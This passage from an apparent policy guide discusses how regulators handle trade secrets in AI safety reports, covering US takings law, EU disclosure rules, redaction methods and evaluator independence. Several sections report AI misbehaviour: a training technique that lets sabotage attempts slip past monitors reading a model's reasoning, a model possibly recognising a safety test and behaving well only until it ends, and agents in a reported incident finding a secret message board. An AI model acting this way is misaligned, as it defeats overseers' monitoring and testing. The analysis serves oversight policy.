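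Another 20 belong to a testing company abroad, and that country's government has forbidden their export. The developer produces its application for permission and the government's reply. The regulator draws no inference from the absence of these 20, but it doesn't count them as passes, and it asks the developer to repeat the tests at home.

The developer deleted the last 15 transcripts under its 30-day policy, two months before the review began. The regulator accepts this explanation at first, but would change its mind if it learned that the developer had kept the transcripts of every successful run from the same week.

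## When safety justifies releasing a trade secret

The regulator in the invented case still has to decide whether anyone outside the closed review should see either of two passages that contain real trade secrets and matter to safety. One describes the training technique that makes the model more capable but its written reasoning less reliable, and the other describes the new test that the low-risk conclusion depends on.

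Whether safety justifies releasing a trade secret depends largely on who would act differently after learning it. If only the regulator can act on a danger, for instance by ordering the developer to fix it, publication adds little. A hospital that uses the model may need to know about a weakness, but probably not its cause. If the regulator's experts can't agree on whether a test works, outside researchers might be able to settle the question, but they would need the details.

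### From closed review to publication

The least intrusive option is to keep the passage in closed review and publish only a conclusion, such as "We examined the test and found it sound." The developer loses nothing, but the public can't check the conclusion.

A summary gives readers more information, but it may also help a rival. A company that learns that a cheap and reliable test exists may start looking for one, even if it doesn't know how the test works.

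If the regulator releases the passage to a confidentiality ring, outside experts can challenge the developer's reasoning while the secret keeps most of its value.

Publication lets anybody check the passage and use it. It also destroys the trade secret for good.

A regulator should normally choose the least intrusive option that deals with the danger, because it can release more information later but can't take back what it has released. An emergency might justify immediate publication if people could protect themselves only by knowing the secret. The regulator can also delay publication. If rivals will probably work out a technique within a year, publishing it after a year does the developer little harm, but the delay doesn't help people at risk now.

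### The promise to Monsanto

In the US, a government that publishes a trade secret may have to pay the owner. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property.

Monsanto made pesticides, which companies had to register with EPA before selling them. Each application included the pesticide's formula and data on health, safety and the environment. Congress twice changed the rules on what EPA could do with that data. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California, explains how the Supreme Court treated each period:

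- **Before 1972**, the law did not mention publication. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that EPA would keep the data secret, so publishing it was not a taking.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, a company could mark its data as a trade secret, and the law then barred EPA from publishing it. Publishing that data later could be a taking, because it would break an explicit promise.
- **After 1978**, the law let EPA publish health, safety and environmental data even if it was a trade secret, though manufacturing processes and some other secrets stayed protected. Monsanto knew the terms when it applied, so publication was not a taking.

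The outcome therefore depended on whether the government had promised secrecy. The Court did not treat silence as a promise, partly because the public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them. A company in that industry should have realised that Congress might come to favour disclosure.

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could not block the law. A later applicant that relied on Monsanto's data had to offer payment, and an arbitrator could set the amount if the companies disagreed. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement and expected Monsanto to claim any remaining compensation from the government afterwards. The Court left the law in force, although Hattingh describes it as striking down part of the law. A taking is unconstitutional only if the owner can't get paid, so a disclosure law that provides for payment can survive even when a company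 loses a valuable secret.

### The Penn Central factors and the tobacco case

Courts usually decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

1. **Expectations.** The court asks whether the owner invested in the property with a reasonable expectation that the government would leave it alone. A developer that filed its report under a promise of confidentiality has a better case than one whose regulator had warned that it might publish.
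2. **Economic impact.** The court compares the value that the owner lost with the value that remains. If a regulator publishes one figure from a large table, the rest of the table may still be worth a lot. If the secret is a single idea, publishing it may leave nothing.
3. **Character of the government's action.** Seizing a building looks more like a taking than applying a general rule that serves the public. Courts also consider how strong the public interest is.

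The factors have no fixed weights. In *Monsanto*, expectations alone settled the matter.

A Massachusetts law failed this kind of challenge in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The law would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce public health risks. Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, but the federal appeals court in Boston found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

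Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, writes that only one court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a formula destroys all its value, and that a total loss is a taking whatever the other factors show. The other thought that the total-loss rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The statute also gave companies no way to claim compensation, which Musser thinks was decisive.

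*Philip Morris* is a warning to AI regulators, but a limited one. It doesn't bind courts in California, New York or Illinois. AI developers also can't argue that the law has let them keep safety tests secret for decades, because the tests are only a few years old.

### Oregon's drug prices

*Stolfi* is more encouraging for regulators. Oregon requires drug companies to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that every use of this public-interest exception would be a taking.

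All three judges rejected that argument. The majority saw no material difference between Oregon's exception and the third period in *Monsanto*, because companies know when they file that the state may publish. It also thought Oregon might publish only part of a secret and leave much of its value intact. It suggested that companies have particularly weak expectations of secrecy for health and safety information, because governments have long required its disclosure.

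The ruling doesn't guarantee that any particular disclosure would be lawful. PhRMA challenged the exception before Oregon had used it, so it had to show that every possible use would be a taking. A company whose formula the state had published would have an easier case. By December 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets under the law, according to PhRMA, and Oregon had published none of them. The state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have been one reason.

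PhRMA also argued that its members had no real choice, because permission to sell a legal product isn't a favour from the government. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in 2015, when it ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over 47% of a crop before they could sell the rest. The Ninth Circuit thought that drugs resembled pesticides more than raisins, because both drugs and pesticides are highly regulated.

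An AI developer would reply that it never accepted such a bargain because its industry has had little regulation. This argument is serious, especially for secrets the developer created before the first AI laws. But the court in the raisin case distinguished laws that require sellers of hazardous substances to disclose the hazards, and a model that could help someone grow a pathogen is more like those substances than like raisins.

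PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it means drug companies can never bring takings claims. The Ninth Circuit's opinion is narrower than that, because the judges repeatedly note that the result will vary from one secret to another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a brief in the case in March (docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

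### xAI's challenge in California

xAI's interest in drug prices comes from its own lawsuit. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers, among other things, the data's sources or owners, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer processed it. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

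xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It claims that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two takings claims. The more ambitious one is that California is in effect appropriating xAI's property, so that the court needn't weigh the *Penn Central* factors at all. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. The other claim is that the law fails the *Penn Central* test.

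In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with those of its competitors. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a company normally has to show that it is likely to win before a judge will suspend a law.

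xAI's main difficulty is that the law asks for so little detail. Hattingh imagines that the company has invented an especially efficient way to filter data. It could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that a summary must give away the secret. xAI is on firmer ground where the law reaches back to models released since 2022, because a company can't now decide to stay out of California in 2022.

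The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

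The regulator in the invented case would learn little from a victory for California, since publishing the developer's new test would reveal much more than a high-level summary does. A victory for xAI could do more damage, depending on why it won. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the First Amendment claim threatens other AI laws more than the trade secret claim does. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win on free speech would give companies a way to attack SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They filed a brief supporting California, but their reasoning is sound. Those laws let developers redact trade secrets, which answers most takings claims, but a developer could still object on free speech grounds to publishing a safety report at all.

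### Showing a secret to the regulator

A developer has a much weaker takings claim if the regulator only reads its secret than if the regulator publishes it. *Monsanto* explains that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A regulator bound by that duty can read the secret without destroying it. Under the *Penn Central* factors, the developer loses little value, should expect officials to inspect its safety records, and faces an ordinary kind of regulation. The claim would be stronger if the regulator's security were careless or if anyone could get the document through a freedom-of-information request.

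Developers can use closed review as an argument against publication. Hattingh counts it in xAI's favour that showing the information to regulators might satisfy some of the public's interest in it. The better a closed review works, the harder it is to justify publication. A regulator that wants to publish a secret should therefore explain what the public will gain beyond what the review already provides.

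### A public-interest exception, or less disclosure

Hattingh proposes an exception for AI laws that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the secret for another reason, such as preventing misuse. Legislators could also name information that always stays secret, such as model weights, or information that a developer must always disclose.

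The US chemicals law already allows disclosure of confidential data when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and Pennsylvania has a comparable rule for storage tanks. Developers that want the legal protection of a proposed federal AI liability law could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

Hattingh wants legislators to act early because of *Monsanto*. If a law always lets developers withhold trade secrets, they may come to expect secrecy, and a court could later protect that expectation. Since he wrote this in September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have adopted trade secret exemptions without this kind of exception. A state could still add one, but as in *Monsanto*, it would have the most effect on evidence that developers file after the change.

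Musser, a law student who used to work on AI policy, makes four suggestions for avoiding takings claims:

1. Rely less on disclosure, and more on numerical performance standards and ordinary legal liability.
2. Where disclosure is useful, make it a condition of some benefit, such as a licence, and don't promise secrecy.
3. Give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, without suing in federal court.
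4. Be ready to defend the law in court, including by arguing that governments have more freedom to act in emergencies and to protect public health.

Musser's second suggestion and Hattingh's exception support each other, since a clause that warns developers about publication is the opposite of a promise not to publish. Musser is less confident that a warning is enough. Some scholars think a government can't make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. His third suggestion is a good safeguard because, if the warning fails in court, the state has to pay but keeps its law.

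The two authors differ more on whether to publish at all. A regulator can enforce a performance standard without telling anyone how the model works. Suppose a law required a developer's monitoring to catch 95 of every 100 planted attempts at sabotage. The developer could keep its training technique secret but would still have to fix the weakness it caused. Publishing the technique would warn people of the danger without fixing the weakness.

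But performance standards are only as good as the tests behind them. If the only evidence that a model meets a standard comes from a secret test, the public again has to trust whoever has seen the test. Musser observes that regulators often choose transparency because they don't know what standard to set, and gives the example of algorithmic fairness, where several sensible definitions can't all be satisfied at once. AI safety testing has a similar problem, so Hattingh's exception is probably more useful for secrets about how a developer measures danger, and Musser's performance standards for secrets about how it builds the model.

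The exception has a drawback that Hattingh doesn't discuss. If a safety test can be published because it is important, developers will have less reason to invest in good tests. Compensation would help here too. Under the pesticide law, the companies that benefited from Monsanto's data had to pay for it. An AI law could likewise make rival developers pay for the published tests they use, which would reduce the amount taxpayers owe.

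### The overriding-interest test in the EU

In the EU, much of this conflict falls under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs public access to documents held by EU bodies. An EU body must refuse a request if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The body must first decide whether release would harm the company. If it would, the body weighs that harm against the reasons for release, and a requester who relies only on the general value of transparency will usually lose.

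In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a report on a clinical trial of PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, with some passages removed. PTC argued that the agency should presume the whole report to be confidential. The court held that the agency could instead examine the report's contents, and that PTC had not explained specifically how releasing the remaining passages would hurt it. The court didn't have to decide whether patients' interests outweighed a real trade secret.

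*Hautala v EFSA* (2019) arose after four members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority for unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The authority withheld the methods and the discussion of the results to protect companies' commercial interests. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal. Under EU environmental law, the public interest automatically overrides commercial interests when information relates to emissions into the environment, and the court held that these studies did.

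Someone seeking an AI developer's test results could not rely on the automatic rule for information about emissions into the environment, because a model's dangerous answers are not emissions. They would have to show that the public interest in release outweighs the developer's commercial interests. The Commission might also refuse under a separate exception in the same Regulation if release would interfere with an open investigation. EU legislators could create an automatic rule for evidence about catastrophic AI risks, which would work rather like Hattingh's exception.

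Margoni and King also cite *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* to support case-by-case review. The Court of Justice held that companies cannot defeat a person's right of access to information simply by invoking trade secrecy, and that an authority must weigh the interests in each case. The ruling concerned data protection, so applying it to AI is Margoni and King's own argument. They want the provider to prove that secrecy is necessary, an authority to decide and record its reasons, and disclosure to be as full as possible.

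### The two secrets in the invented case

The regulator decides to keep the training technique secret. Its earlier attempts to summarise that passage failed, but its expert has since tested versions of the model from before and after the developer applied the technique. Reviewers who read the model's written reasoning missed 10 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage with the earlier version and 30 with the later one. The regulator can publish those numbers without revealing the technique, and customers who monitor the model will know to use other methods besides reading its reasoning.

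Publishing the technique itself would probably make the public less safe, because it would show every rival how to build a model that is more capable and harder to monitor. An American state that lost a takings case could also owe about $400 million, if the technique is worth that much to the developer and publication destroyed all of that value. The regulator would do better to follow Musser's first suggestion and, if the law allows, require the developer to catch the sabotage attempts in some other way.

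The expert thinks the new test is sound, but the low-risk conclusion depends on her being right, so the regulator shows the test to a confidentiality ring of six outside specialists for 30 days. Four agree with her. The other two think a dangerous model could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

So much disagreement about the central evidence gives the regulator a good reason to let more researchers examine the test. It proposes to publish the method but not the questions, because developers could train their models to pass known questions. Publishing the method would also let other developers use the test on their own models, a safety benefit that closed review can't provide.

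Whether the regulator may do this depends on the law under which the developer filed its report:

- **A law that warned of publication** puts the regulator in the strongest position, as in the third period of *Monsanto*. It should still offer arbitration in case a court disagrees.
- **A law that promised secrecy** means that the regulator should expect to pay, and it needs legal authority to override the promise.
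- **A law like SB 53**, which lets developers redact trade secrets and gives officials no power to restore them, doesn't allow the regulator to publish the method.
- **EU law** would require the regulator to accept that the harm is real, since the developer has proved it, and then to show that the public interest outweighs it. The dispute among the six specialists is much better evidence of that than a general appeal to openness.

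If compensation is due, an arbitrator has to estimate how long the secret would have lasted. Suppose the developer says the test saves it $6 million a year and rivals would need two years to invent something similar, so it asks for $12 million. The regulator then shows that two university groups are close to the same idea and will probably publish within nine months, which reduces the figure to $4.5 million. If five rivals adopt the test and share the cost equally, each pays $900,000.

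If specialists dispute a secret test and the law does not let the regulator publish it, the regulator can still announce that it does not accept a low-risk conclusion based on that test. The developer can then release the method or support its conclusion with a second test that outsiders already know.

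## Writing the public summary or redacted version

The regulator in the invented case has ruled on all 40 redactions, and 36 will stay in some form. Nine of those need summaries, and the two trade secrets that matter to safety need their own careful wording. Almost no one outside the review will read anything but the public version, so careless drafting could waste months of work.

### Five steps

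1. **Mark each redaction where it occurs**, and indicate roughly how much text is missing. In the table of contents of its February 2026 report, Anthropic kept the number of the removed appendix, 7.7. But that entry and the next one both point to page 100, so readers can't tell whether the appendix was a paragraph or fifty pages long.
2. **Name the ground.** Readers may accept a safety reason and still doubt a commercial one, so "confidential" is too vague. If half a passage is a trade secret and the other half could help someone misuse the model, the regulator should split the passage and label each half.
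3. **Replace the content** with a description, a count or a range. Anthropic removed METR's detailed description of the data behind its November 2026 assessment, so METR published a shorter list instead. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the list. It includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, so readers can at least see what kinds of evidence METR had.
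4. **State whether anything material is missing**, and which conclusions depend on it. The statement should also cover evidence that was never in the document. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did this by listing the unpublished tests, monitoring and survey behind Anthropic's section.
5. **Have someone who has read the full version confirm** that the public version gives a fair picture.

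The developer can write the first draft, since it knows the material best, but someone who does not work for the developer should confirm it. For the pilot report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) also asked an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate, and let its technical employees read the redacted text. This was a useful extra check because many people could have noticed a misleading public version, though they might not have felt free to complain about it outside the company.

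Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of its August 2026 report. According to The Next Web, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model called the draft largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published that criticism. A developer's own model can't replace an independent reader, but a human reader should answer the same three questions.

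### How much a summary has to convey

International trade law has a good standard for summaries of confidential evidence. In an anti-dumping investigation, a government checks whether foreign companies are exporting goods at unfairly low prices. Companies hand over their costs and prices in confidence, and their opponents normally see only a summary. Article 6.5.1 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires the summary to be detailed enough to permit "a reasonable understanding of the substance" of the confidential information. A company can claim that something is impossible to summarise, but only in exceptional circumstances, and it must explain why. In a 2011 dispute over Chinese fasteners, the WTO's Appellate Body added that the detail required depends on the information, but the summary must allow the other parties to respond and defend their interests.

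Trade officials often meet this standard with an index. If a company's costs over three years were $40 million, $50 million and $60 million, the summary can give them as 100, 125 and 150. Readers see the trend but not the amounts. An AI developer could do the same with the number of attacks on its systems each month. An index would not work for redaction 12, though, because the secret is a ratio, which the index would reveal.

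The EU's Code of Practice is less demanding than the trade standard. Its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that is as safe as an earlier one. A developer could meet the requirement for a "high-level description" with a paragraph that leaves readers unable to judge the risks or the safeguards. The trade standard is therefore a better guide for a regulator, with "substance" meaning whatever the redacted passage contributes to the safety argument.

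A quick way to test a summary is to ask whether it would still be true if the hidden passage contained much better or much worse news. If it would, the summary is too vague. A sentence in the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report fails this test. It says that AI had sped up the company's work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

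Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess of 1.97, but it would have been equally true if the figure had been 1.2. A reader who wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research would react very differently to those two figures.

### Two summaries of redaction 12

Suppose the ratio of computing power behind redaction 12 is 3, and the regulator's expert thinks the argument on that page works only if the ratio is below 5. The developer offers this replacement text:

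> [Redacted: trade secret. The developer used more computing power to train this model than its predecessor, in line with normal progress between generations.]

This would be true if the ratio were 1.1, and a developer could defend it if the ratio were 20, since nobody has defined "normal". The regulator asks for this instead:

> [Redaction 12: one number, withheld as a trade secret. The developer used between two and four times as much computing power to train this model as its predecessor. The argument on this page needs the ratio to be below five. An official who has read the number confirms that it is between two and four.]

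A reader can now follow the argument and dispute it, for example by arguing that the limit should be three rather than five. A rival probably learns little beyond what outside researchers could estimate.

The regulator should fix its ranges before looking at the number, for instance 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. If officials drew a new range around each withheld number, readers would soon learn to guess the middle. A fixed range can hide too much when the number is close to the limit, which here is 5. Had the ratio been 4.8, readers told only that it was "between 4 and 8" could not have judged whether the argument worked. The regulator would then have to disclose that the ratio was below 5 but close to it, because readers need to know when the margin is narrow.

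### What a redaction summary statement covers

METR puts a redaction summary statement near the top of its recent reports on companies' confidential material, so readers know whether the companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that none of the four companies had removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted it. The Hugging Face report has a nearly identical statement about OpenAI.

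As Wijk and colleagues explain in the Hugging Face report, the statement is about important information that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. OpenAI could have removed something important without changing the statement, as long as the text described the gap. Readers could easily take the statement to mean that nothing important is missing. METR calls a less favourable statement "qualified", much as financial auditors give a qualified opinion when they have reservations about a company's accounts. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR didn't think these removals were serious enough to qualify the statement.

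A clean statement is therefore good evidence that the reviewers didn't feel forced to leave out something important without disclosing the omission. It doesn't show whether another expert would have agreed about what was important. It also covers only what a company removed from the reviewers' text, not what the company never showed them. In the November assessment, METR disclosed separately that Anthropic had held back some relevant information as too sensitive.

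The November statement was heavily qualified because Anthropic had removed so much. METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

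thezvi thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it could print. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A reader who knows only that the missing evidence was important can't safely guess which way it pointed.

In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR left in criticisms that Anthropic had answered privately and marked them as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why the model was more willing than earlier ones to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation. METR disclosed more in another case, where it had worried that training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It said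 that further information from Anthropic had made it less worried, but also that an automated scan had failed for 4% of the tasks and that people at Anthropic had then checked whether those tasks looked any worse than the rest.

A regulator can make its statement more specific by connecting the redactions to its conclusions. Assuming that the law lets the regulator in the invented case publish the new test's method, its statement might read:

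> This version contains 36 redactions. In our view, 25 of them do not affect any safety conclusion, and nine have summaries that let readers follow the argument. Redaction 17 hides a training technique, and we have published its measured effect on monitoring. Redaction 31 hides the questions used in the new safety test, and the developer's low-risk conclusion depends on that test. Six outside specialists have read the test, and two of them doubt that it works.

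### Excerpts and paraphrases in the Hugging Face report

The report on the Hugging Face attack was especially difficult to redact because the best evidence of how OpenAI's agents had reasoned was what the agents had written to themselves. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts of this reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, presumably because competitors can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models.

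Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the other excerpts and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. Where they weren't sure what part of the original meant, they put that part in angle brackets. They disclosed that any bold type was their own. Footnotes record some smaller removals where they occur, such as figures for transcript length. One agent had chosen a name for itself that OpenAI considered partly confidential, so the investigators replaced the end of the name with "[big]" throughout.

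These marks let a reader separate what an agent wrote from what the investigators thought it meant. A paraphrase can still lose a lot, including tone. One agent that discovered the secret message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" The report paraphrases another agent's thoughts about an earlier clue as a plain remark that the clue was important. A reader can't tell whether the second agent was just as excited or calm.

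Readers also can't assume that the thirty raw excerpts are typical. They come from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and anyone allowed only thirty quotations would prefer the clearest and most striking. The excerpts show that some agents reasoned this way, but the investigators' counts are much better evidence of how many did. A regulator with a similar limit could choose half of its excerpts at random and label them as random. It could also have a second official compare every paraphrase with the original.

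The investigators disclosed that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These changes don't count as redactions, so the report doesn't mark them with brackets. Some probably made the report more accurate, but a softer adjective can mislead a reader as much as a missing number. A regulator should therefore record each change a developer asks for and publish a list of the ones it accepted.

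### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working at two developers at once.

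According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

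Even given those replies, the sources could still be right about part of the talks. Approval rights and redaction rights are also more similar than they sound. An approval right lets a company stop a report because it dislikes the conclusion, which a right to redact confidential facts does not. But Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can remove most of the evidence and leave only the conclusion.

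The evaluators had already published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because a developer can punish an evaluator without breaking any contract, by not inviting it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

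Anthropic announced a partial settlement on 15 October. According to a Reuters story carried by Channel NewsAsia, it is developing three levels of access with different publication rights:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
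| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level, and six of its staff have company computers and office space. It still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights afterwards. So the evaluator examining one of the most dangerous subjects still needs the company's permission to publish. Safety is a reason for caution about that subject, but a right to redact would protect dangerous details without giving Anthropic a veto over the findings.

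METR's heavily redacted November assessment isn't a fair test of these terms. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, where he wrote that the work had begun well before the new programme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

A regulator can avoid most of this dispute by setting the terms when it appoints an expert. The developer can propose redactions and give reasons, but the regulator decides. The regulator should also ask whether the expert has already signed a contract with the developer that limits what she can publish or even tell the regulator.

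### Redactions that fail

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. Sony supplied confidential figures for the case, and somebody blacked them out with a marker pen. The ink looked solid on paper, but the numbers were legible in the scanned copy that the court published. Reporters could see that Sony's game *The Last of Us Part II* had cost about $220 million to make. The court took the file down, but the figures had already spread online.

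Digital redactions can leave hidden text recoverable. A black box drawn over a sentence in a PDF may leave the sentence underneath, where anyone can copy it. Deleted words can also survive in bookmarks, comments or the spreadsheet behind a chart. Even the width of a black bar can help someone guess a hidden name. The safest method is to delete the words from the original document, insert a label in their place, create a new file, and search that file for every removed term. The label can tell readers how much is missing with a phrase such as "one number" or "about two paragraphs".

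A redaction can also fail because someone works out the secret from other details. Suppose the public version in the invented case hides the ratio on page 34, but page 61 mentions that training took 90 days on 100,000 processors. The developer's report on the previous model, published a year earlier, gives 60 days on 50,000 processors of the same kind. A rival needs only one line of arithmetic:

(90 × 100,000) / (60 × 50,000) = 3

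None of these four numbers looks secret by itself. Two accurate summaries can also reveal more together than either does alone. If one regulator publishes the ratio as two to four and another publishes it as three to five, readers can work out that it is between three and four.

Readers can identify people in the same way. In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to look for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters on the list shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal district. These details let her pick out his medical records. An incident report that omits a contractor's name but keeps her office, her job title and the date of her night shift might identify her to all her colleagues.

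Before publication, the regulator should therefore give the draft to someone who has never read the full version and ask her to recover as much of the withheld information as she can. She should know the industry, have signed the same confidentiality terms as the other experts, and spend at least a day searching the developer's earlier reports, job advertisements and conference talks. In the invented case, she finds the processor numbers on page 61, and the regulator replaces them with "several months on a large cluster of processors".

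## Fair treatment of the developer

The regulator in the invented case has prepared a public version that includes the method of the developer's new safety test, which the developer badly wants to keep secret. Nobody can undo publication, so the developer needs a chance to object and to go to court before it happens. The developer also needs a chance to reply before the regulator fines it or declares its model dangerous, because a developer can sometimes explain evidence that looks damning to an outsider.

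### A limited request

If the regulator asked for "everything about safety", it would store secrets it doesn't need, any of which could leak, and the developer couldn't tell when its answer was complete. The regulator avoids both problems if it names the documents it wants and gives its reasons. However, it loses some surprise because the developer learns what it suspects, and it may have to ask again if its first request was too narrow.

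The regulator doesn't have to prove beforehand that a document matters. In *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Commission was investigating a Dutch electricity company, SEP, under competition law over its dealings with its main gas supplier, Gasunie. The Commission demanded SEP's contract to buy gas from the Norwegian firm Statoil. SEP complained that the lower court had required only a correlation between the request and the suspected infringement, but the European Court of Justice rejected the complaint. By that standard, an AI regulator could demand a transcript because it might show whether the low-risk conclusion is true.

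### Notice, reasons and a court

SEP worried less about the Commission than about the Dutch government. The Commission had to send the most important documents in its competition cases to national authorities, and the Dutch ministry that would receive the contract also dealt with Gasunie, SEP's main supplier. Gasunie could have learned what a rival was charging.

The Court relied on a safeguard that dates from *Akzo v Commission* (1986). In that case a small British firm, ECS, had complained that the chemical company Akzo was using low prices to force it out of a market. The Commission gave ECS documents that Akzo considered confidential, and told Akzo of its decision only afterwards. The Court annulled the decision, although ECS had already seen the documents. Under the rule as the Court restated it for SEP, if the Commission wants to pass on a document that a company calls secret, it must:

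1. let the company give its views;
2. decide whether the document contains business secrets, and give reasons;
3. notify the company of the decision;
4. give the company an opportunity to ask the Court to prevent the disclosure before it happens.

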